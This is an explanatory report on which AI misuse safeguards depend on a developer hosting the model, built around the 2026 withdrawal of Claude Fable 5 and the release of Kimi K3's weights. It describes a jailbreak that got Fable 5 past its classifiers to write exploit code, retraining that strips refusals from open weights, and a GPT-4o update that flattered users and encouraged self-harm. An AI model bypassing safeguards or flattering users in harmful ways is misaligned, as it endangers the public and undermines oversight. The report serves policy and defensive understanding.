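# Which AI safety controls depend on hosted chat models, and what happens to them when deployment changes

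## What a hosted chat model allows its developer to do

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data. Anyone who holds the weights can run, copy and alter the model. Most users never hold the weights. They type into a website or app, and the company's servers send back a reply. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, built much of their protection against misuse around this arrangement, and some of that protection doesn't work without it.

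Other arrangements are now common. A model's deployment form factor is who runs it, on whose machine, and whether it answers a person or acts by itself. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or another company controls, and users reach it over a network. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People can run such a model themselves or buy access from a third-party host, a company that runs open-weight models it did not develop. Inference means using a trained model, and on-device inference means doing so on the user's own phone or computer. An agent is a model placed in software that lets it take many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human review between steps. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) attributes much of an agent's ability to that software, including its loops of tool use and its lasting memory, so the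 same weights can be a modest chatbot in one product and a capable agent in another.

### Which models can leave the data centre

Size decides this first. The memory that a model's weights take up follows from a simple rule:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers can shrink a model through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

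OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models with 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for uncompressed weights, the larger model would need about 234 gigabytes, or three of the 80-gigabyte processors common in data centres. OpenAI instead stored more than 90% of the parameters at 4.25 bits, which reduced the file to about 65 gigabytes (listed as 60.8 GiB). The larger model therefore fits on one of these processors, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

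The arithmetic holds up on personal computers. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026), a study of how fast compressed models run, lists a 12.1-gigabyte version of gpt-oss-20b that worked on a MacBook Pro, a Mac Studio and a desktop graphics card. The rule gives a minimum size. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in the same study, compressed to a nominal 4 bits, takes up 7.0 gigabytes where the rule predicts 6, and a running model needs more memory for the conversation itself. Running and retraining the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Third-party hosts supply these to users who lack them.

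### The path of one request

A biologist and someone with worse intentions might use identical wording to ask a hosted model for help with a failing experiment on a respiratory virus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes the safeguards that apply before the user gets an answer.

Hosting a chat model allows its developer to apply different rules to different accounts. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it has assessed as higher risk, and a more permissive one to organisations it has vetted for biology research. A business that has built the model into its own product can attach an identifier to each customer's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one customer without cutting off the others.

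The text then goes through a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that checks requests or replies and blocks some of them. OpenAI's initial classifier is a fast one that detects whether the conversation touches biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It passes any conversation that does to a slower classifier.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests by changing its weights. OpenAI scored the model's refusals separately from the classifiers. On severe biology prompts, Astra's responses received 0.998 out of 1 for safety, compared with 0.943 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trains the refusals and the classifiers separately, so a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

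In higher-risk uses, further classifiers track patterns in the model's internal activity as it writes its reply, and can pause the output while another check runs. That check is a slower classifier, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It sorts the reply into a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes steering the answer away from spam or malware instead, by adding instructions to the model's system prompt in the middle of a conversation.

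In usage monitoring, the host analyses stored or live traffic, tied to accounts, to find misuse. Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries for a whole account, which helps it find misuse that looks harmless one message at a time, such as an automated influence campaign. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The outcome can range from extra monitoring to a ban.

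The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses the term defence-in-depth for this stacking of safeguards, each of which has known limits. OpenAI argues more specifically that a person trying to build a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a single answer that slips through matters less than the combined friction of refusals, blocks and bans. Much of that friction depends on the host being able to recognise the same person coming back, which OpenAI's argument assumes.

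### Five conditions behind the safeguards

A developer that hosts a chat model runs the model, sees the traffic, can tie that traffic to an account, and can change or stop the model later. The chat format also means that a person reads each reply before it has any effect.

A developer that hosts its model can surround it with software that users cannot remove. Tse and colleagues trace three standard controls to this ability: identity checks on customers, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model is used. Refusal training also depends on hosting. Refusals work without the developer's servers, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model, which is why the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. Developers usually add watermarks, hidden patterns that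 let a detector with the right key recognise AI output, while their servers generate the text. However, some developers sell customers the ability to retrain a hosted model, and Tse and colleagues note that this can also override its safety training.

Contracts partly determine how much traffic a developer sees. A developer needs only brief access to screen a message as it passes, but finding a pattern over several weeks requires a stored log, which business customers with sensitive data may object to. On a help page in June 2026, Anthropic set a minimum retention period of 30 days for prompts and replies on its strongest models, even when customers reached them through other companies' clouds. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that by September Anthropic was backing away from the requirement under pressure from business customers.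 Anthropic announced a new system that would eventually give them the privacy protections of zero retention.

When users have accounts, the host can warn, restrict or ban them. This control is limited because users can split a harmful project across several accounts so that each step is permissible by itself, which OpenAI plans for.

After releasing a hosted model, its developer can change it, for example by adding a filter, or withdraw it, ending all use of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluation found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. A developer can also loosen a safeguard that proves too strict. Claude Fable 5 switches some flagged requests to a less capable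 model. Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that retuning this safeguard after release cut such switches on biology requests by about 85%.

The human reader matters because a chat reply has no effect in the world until somebody acts on it. An honest user may notice a mistake, and even a dishonest user, who won't object, still has to carry out each step at human speed and with human skill.

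| Safeguard | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | None of the five |
| Refusal training | Developer runs the model (otherwise others can retrain it) |
| Safety classifiers | Developer runs the model and sees the traffic, at least in passing |
| Usage monitoring | Developer runs the model, sees the traffic and can tie it to an account |
| Bans and vetted access | Developer runs the model and can tie traffic to an account |
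| Watermarks | Developer runs the model |
| Repairs and withdrawal | Developer runs the model and can change or stop it |
| The user's own check | A person reads each reply |

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is the exception in the table. Tse and colleagues argue that nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never learned, although a user can still supply the missing information. Results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering sharply reduced what models knew about biological risks, and another in which it had little effect on gpt-oss.

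### What each change should remove

If the table is right, it predicts what a change of form factor will do.

Moving from chat to agents should remove the human reader but leave the developer's four powers in place, provided the developer still hosts the model. Filters, logs and bans still work, but there is less time to use them before harm occurs. A monitor can catch up while a person reads a chat reply, but an agent may take its next action before the monitor has finished checking the last one. OpenAI runs a monitor while Astra uses tools, and the monitor can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. The effect on refusals is harder to predict. They are trained into the weights and should survive, yet OpenAI has added training environments that teach its models to act safely as well as to answer safely, which suggests that it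 does not rely on training in safe answers to produce safe actions.

Running a model on a locked device, such as a phone whose maker controls the software, should mainly prevent the developer from monitoring usage and linking it to an account, because the phone generates the replies and no server needs to keep a record. Refusals and any filters on the device should still work, because the lock stops the owner from retraining the model and the maker can send a new version with the next software update.

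Releasing a model's weights should remove all four of the developer's powers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what a developer can do before release: update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. Afterwards it can do none of these to the copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI warned that determined attackers could retrain its released model, gpt-oss, to get past its refusals, and that OpenAI would be unable to add protections or revoke access. It also warned that businesses might have to rebuild for themselves the safeguards that surround its hosted models. Casper and colleagues compare this with the GPT-4o rollback, noting that gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month and that nobody could recall those copies.

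The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and its main concern is harm from highly motivated attackers. Tse and colleagues think the skill barrier protects less than it seems to, because one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for others to download.

These are all predictions based on how the safeguards work, and the cases from 2025 and 2026 could contradict them. For instance, a host may not use a power it has, or a company that has lost one may find a substitute.

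The three changes are also independent of one another. An agent can run on its developer's servers, as Astra does. With on-device inference, the owner can retrain a model that runs from downloaded weights on a home computer, but not one on a locked phone. When a third party hosts an open-weight model, the host gains the powers that the developer gave up, and can screen messages, keep logs and close accounts on its own servers. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and usage monitoring to shift to hosts in this way, though a customer who dislikes them can leave and download the weights. None of the five conditions holds for an agent that runs unattended on its owner's machine from downloaded weights, and OpenAI designed its open-weight gpt-oss models for agentic work.

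A single model can be released in several of these forms in turn. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access to its GLM-5.3 model, then offered it more widely as a hosted service. It published the weights, a step that a developer cannot reverse, only after finishing its safety evaluations.

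## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional filter. In those three weeks Anthropic used most of the powers that hosting gives a developer. It could cut off all users at once but couldn't cut off only those the order targeted.

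### One model in two tiers

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. A developer can offer the same weights with different safeguards to different users only while it controls who sends requests to the model.

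Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user receives a notice. Someone whose harmless question is flagged by mistake still gets an answer from a capable model, so Anthropic could flag requests more broadly. At launch it rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry, although more than 95% of all sessions involved no rerouting.

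Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safety margin the company built into its cybersecurity classifiers. Requests range from ordinary debugging, through searches for security flaws (which defenders and attackers both carry out), to building a full attack. Anthropic started blocking among requests that were probably harmless, rather than at the ambiguous ones in the middle, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected users to find the false alarms frustrating.

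The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, and if that behaviour lies inside the margin, it was probably harmless anyway. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, is much more serious. Anthropic paid outside testers to look for one before the launch, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make finding one so slow and expensive that it could catch the attacker first.

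### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or inside the United States, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can use such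 a letter to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule needs.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Asking users for their nationality at sign-up would not have solved the problem. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to businesses, points out that many requests come from internal tools and autonomous agents that companies have connected to the model. An American company's account may carry the prompts of a foreign employee or contractor, so Anthropic could not work out the nationality of the person behind each request from the account. It would have needed that information to withdraw the models selectively, but control of the servers was enough to withdraw them completely.

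In his letter, Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the administration had demonstrated a grave vulnerability, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix it or pull the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), officials blamed the company's "recklessness" and said that the bypass gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

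A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the government gave no details in its first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that the same standard would therefore halt new releases across the industry.

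Public evidence doesn't settle who refused what. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments, and confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested its safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's case has to rest on how much harm a rare failure could do.

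The order's legal basis is also uncertain. According to another law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated access to a model as an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the model's technology is a considerable stretch. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. None of this delayed the shutdown, which took a few hours. Because one company can withdraw a hosted model with one decision, such an order can take full effect before any court has examined it.

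### A return in stages

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 remained off. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so Anthropic no longer had to know each person's nationality, the difficulty that had caused the general shutdown. It only had to recognise approved organisations, which its account system could do.

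The government was now in effect choosing the customers, and Anthropic carried out its choices. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI said it had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports widespread criticism that the government's choice of "trusted" companies was unfair and opaque.

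Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services the next day, and said it would restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

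Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks in general. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic added the classifier on its own servers, so it applied to every user without anyone having to install it.

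### How much the shutdown removed

While the models were off, Anthropic tested whether other models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. It found that several less capable models could, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Every model it tested, even the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. On the day of the order, the company had said that other public models could find these flaws without any bypass.

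Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone who has Amazon's report can check it fairly easily by repeating the test on Kimi K2.7. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, cites a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and called them "questions normal defenders would ask". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

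The shutdown therefore removed very little of the specific ability that had prompted it. Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout, and nobody could have switched off the copies of Kimi K2.7 that people had already downloaded. Opus 4.8 also receives the requests that Fable 5 blocks. It has its own cybersecurity filters, but rerouting can send a flagged request to a model that can do the same work. Rerouting protects against the abilities that only the stronger model has, and Amazon's technique didn't give access to those.

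A better argument for the shutdown is that other jailbreaks may have existed that nobody had yet found. The model underneath Fable 5's safeguards is far better than Kimi K2.7 at finding and exploiting software flaws, and one successful bypass might have been a sign of wider ones. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. Switching the model off removed that risk for nineteen days, but it also took Mythos 5 away from the people using it to repair software. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, argues that the order hurt cyber defenders. Whether the shutdown was worthwhile depends on how likely a serious jailbreak was in those weeks, and neither side has published an estimate.

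### Vetted access to cyber models

Anthropic had been restricting its strongest cyber abilities to chosen customers since April 2026, when it started Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how partners would use Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, to find and fix flaws in their own systems. CyberScoop counted roughly 50 partners at first and reported in June that Anthropic was adding about 150 more in 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way protects many people through a few organisations, but it leaves out small security firms and independent researchers.

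Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, introduced in October, that security professionals can apply for if the classifiers would otherwise interrupt their legitimate work. Approved users get models with fewer blocks, and Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into one of the three levels. People on the free plan can't join. Under an earlier version of the rules, customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data, and organisations with a zero-retention agreement had to set up a separate workspace. Access therefore depended on Anthropic being able to see what customers did as well as knowing who they were.

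OpenAI runs a similar programme, first called Trusted Access for Cyber and now Daybreak Access. In OpenAI's published example for GPT-5.5, an ordinary user who asks for a working exploit of a known flaw gets a refusal or a defensive alternative, while a vetted user gets exploit code for a demonstration. Individual applicants must verify their identity and protect their accounts with hardware security keys, small devices that make a stolen password useless by itself. Companies apply through an administrator, and OpenAI may ask about their security work before deciding. OpenAI's earlier terms barred approved organisations from passing the access on to their own customers, because OpenAI had not vetted those customers. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that access to an earlier restricted model could also be limited on outside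 platforms, because OpenAI can see less there about who is using the model and why.

Under a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic may ask people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to prove who they are. Techzine (2026) speculated that the company wanted these identity checks so that it could bring Fable 5 back, but Anthropic said only that they help keep its services safe. Users submit a selfie and a government identity document; student cards and employee badges are not accepted. Persona, an outside firm, holds the selfies and documents on Anthropic's behalf.

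These checks would not have let Anthropic obey the June order selectively. The policy doesn't apply to business subscriptions, and checking who opened an account reveals little about who later sends requests through a company's software. The checks are more useful against someone who returns under a new name after a ban.

Vetting also depends on partners preventing others from using their access. The German technology site Apfelpatient mentions reports of unauthorised access to Mythos before the June expansion, but doesn't say who gained access or how. If a login leaks, the host can still close the account.

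### The same order after a release of weights

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, Amazon's bypass would hardly have mattered by the time the same letter arrived three days later. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could have run the model without Anthropic's classifiers and trained away its refusals.

| What Anthropic did as host | What it could have done with the weights public |
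|---|---|
| Gave Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to vetted partners | Nothing comparable: every download would contain the model behind both |
| Sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 | Reroute requests on its own servers only |
| Added a classifier for Amazon's technique | Publish the classifier and hope that other hosts use it |
| Switched the model off | Close its own service and take down its own download page |

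An order would still have had some effect. Most users would have relied on third-party hosts, and the government could have pressed American ones to stop offering the model, which would have inconvenienced ordinary customers. But a foreign intelligence service that had downloaded a copy could have kept running it on its own computers, and Lutnick's letter gave such services as the reason for the order.

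Public weights would also have changed the negotiations. In June the government withheld the licence until Anthropic had built a new classifier and made commitments about security. Anthropic could still have promised all of this, but the promises would have covered only customers who still used its own service. Lutnick's right to reimpose the controls would have had little effect on the copies already in circulation.

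Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself, whereas access to a hosted model may not count as an export at all. Yet hosted access is easier to control in practice. The government could stop it within hours, while Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that nobody can practically contain the global distribution of weights once a developer has published them. American law has also treated published material more leniently than secret technology.

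An order could have kept the weights from spreading only if it had come before 9 June. The executive order that President Trump signed that month asks developers to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. A review at that stage could work for both open-weight and hosted models, but the order is voluntary and addressed to companies that cooperate with Washington. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, an AI and national security nonprofit, told Thomas and colleagues that there was still a "question mark" over how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker guardrails. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July.

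## The release of Kimi K3's weights in July 2026

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, opened Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights later that month. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* described K3 as the company's most capable model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. On 23 July the British and American government testing institutes published a joint assessment of K3's hacking abilities, and on 27 July Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Moonshot therefore had all of a host's powers for eleven days, but since then it has had them only over customers who use its own service.

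Moonshot's release notice, carried in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*, allows anyone to download K3 for internal research or to build it into a product for end users. But a company that sells models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, according to the licence clause quoted in Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds this threshold. The clause doesn't require hosts to screen requests or check who their customers are.

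### The assessment of 23 July

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave K3 two kinds of task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the first, "The Last Ones", as a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network, works alone, and can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

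The second test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs website code in the Chrome browser. The lowest levels include triggering a crash, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American models' average score.

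| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full completions in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two most reliable |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Vulnerabilities taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

K3 was nevertheless better than any earlier open-weight model in these tests. GLM-5.2, the previous leader, reached step 11 on average and scored 24% on ExploitBench.

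K3's single completion shows that it can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network by itself. A real network would be harder to break into, because the simulation has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route its builders deliberately included. The institutes called the results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

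K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do, but the publicly sold versions have them on. The table therefore compares the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer could do with them. A customer without vetted access would have faced classifiers on the American models and very few obstacles on K3, so the practical gap was narrower than 32% against 76%. K3 may have been more useful for some tasks.

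Moonshot was still K3's only host when the institutes published these results. It could have put a classifier in front of the model, as Anthropic had done with Fable 5, but nothing blocked the offensive work. The institutes did not say whether Moonshot had relaxed any safeguards for their tests. Unless it had, K3 was weakly protected before anyone could download it, so open weights don't explain the weakness. After the release, Moonshot could no longer add protections to the copies people had downloaded.

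### What Moonshot gave up

After 27 July, Moonshot could no longer monitor or filter the use of K3 on other machines, ban the people using it there, or watermark the text they generated. It could have published a filter with the weights, but Casper and colleagues say such tools are trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

After the release, Moonshot could no longer patch or withdraw the copies people had downloaded. It can publish a better version, and most people will probably move to it, since newer models are usually more capable. But someone who prefers the old version for its weaknesses can keep using it.

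A developer can try to replace these powers with legal terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% referred to an acceptable-use policy, and 61.4% had permissive licences, which grant broad rights that conflict with such a policy. The paper adds that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect violations. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the licence prohibited it.

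Two protections remain in the file itself: the model's training to refuse and any gaps in its knowledge. Refusals are the weaker protection because a fairly small amount of retraining can usually remove them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models on Hugging Face that people have modified to disable safeguards. Refusals can also weaken by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users damaged a model's safety training while adapting it to harmless work, and standard tests often missed the change.

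In K3's case, the hacking tests suggest that an attacker would have little to remove.

### Safeguards built into the weights

Some developers have tried to find out before a release how dangerous the model could become, or to make its protections harder to remove.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it as an agent on security puzzles. The retrained models still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models,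 the retrained gpt-oss may have added slightly to what was possible in biology.

This was a reason to publish the weights, but it did not make them harder to misuse. The conclusion also depends on attackers having no better training methods or tools than OpenAI had in 2025. Retraining methods improve, and each year people can connect the same weights to better agent software. The same procedure would probably give the opposite answer for a model as strong as the best closed ones, and the developer would then have to withhold the weights.

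Filtering the training data goes further, because it tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start and so leave nothing for retraining to restore. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When they attacked the models by training them on that kind of text, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. The models' unrelated abilities did not suffer. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

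The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. This weakness matters more for agents, which search routinely, than for a chatbot without tools. K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters as the filtered models. Larger models may learn a subject from fewer examples, in which case the filter would have to let less dangerous material through.

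Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering works for whole scientific fields but poorly for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing. They leave open whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model that had never read about software flaws would be a poor programmer, and K3's customers mainly use it for programming.

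A third approach is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published a well-known version whose safeguards lasted through hundreds of steps of hostile training. Other researchers then broke it by making small changes to the attacker's settings, which suggests that the model had learned to resist only the attacks it was trained against. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so they think developers can only hope to make harmful retraining expensive enough to put people off.

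Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot measured the ability of K3's successor to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Moonshot announced the model on 24 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November. The reduction was a notable change for Moonshot, since K3 had attempted attacks for government testers without hindrance three months earlier.

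The safeguard in K3.1 Pro is probably shallow, however. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Casper and colleagues observe that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, so the ability may be suppressed rather than absent, and someone with the weights could try to train it back. They could also download K3, from which Moonshot had removed nothing.

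### The lag behind closed models

The release matters less if closed models with strong safeguards are far ahead, because defenders then have time to use those models to repair software before similar abilities appear in a model that nobody supervises.

Shortly before K3's weights came out, AISI estimated how many months open-weight models lagged behind closed models at hacking. For each open-weight model, it looked for earlier closed models with about the same score and counted the months between the release dates. The first comparison used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering programs and breaking encryption. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could do 18 of the tasks, while 8 required ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task.

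On these short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. On the network attack, The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test on one leading model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse than an older and weaker Claude model on the network attack. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

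AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them. When a model gets stuck halfway, the result also doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

K3's lag behind the best American models depends on the measure. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, and K3 completed it once in July, a lag of about three months. On ExploitBench, K3 had not got as far with any vulnerability as the best American models got with half of them. The three-month lag is most relevant to an attacker who needs only one success and can try repeatedly without being noticed. Attacking a well-maintained browser requires the ability that K3 lacked on ExploitBench.

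Later figures don't show the gap steadily narrowing. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that GLM-5.3, the index's leading open-weight model, is six to seven months behind. Barry's method differs from AISI's, so the two results can't establish that the gap has widened. Meanwhile, the closed models have improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no planted route. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed.

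GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. A lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight model of similar ability between January and April 2027. That is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight developers would match the large jumps that closed models had made since April. If they do, defenders have a few months to use the stronger models first.

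### Third-party hosts

K3's size decides who can run it. Moonshot stores the weights in a 4-bit format, so the rule for memory gives

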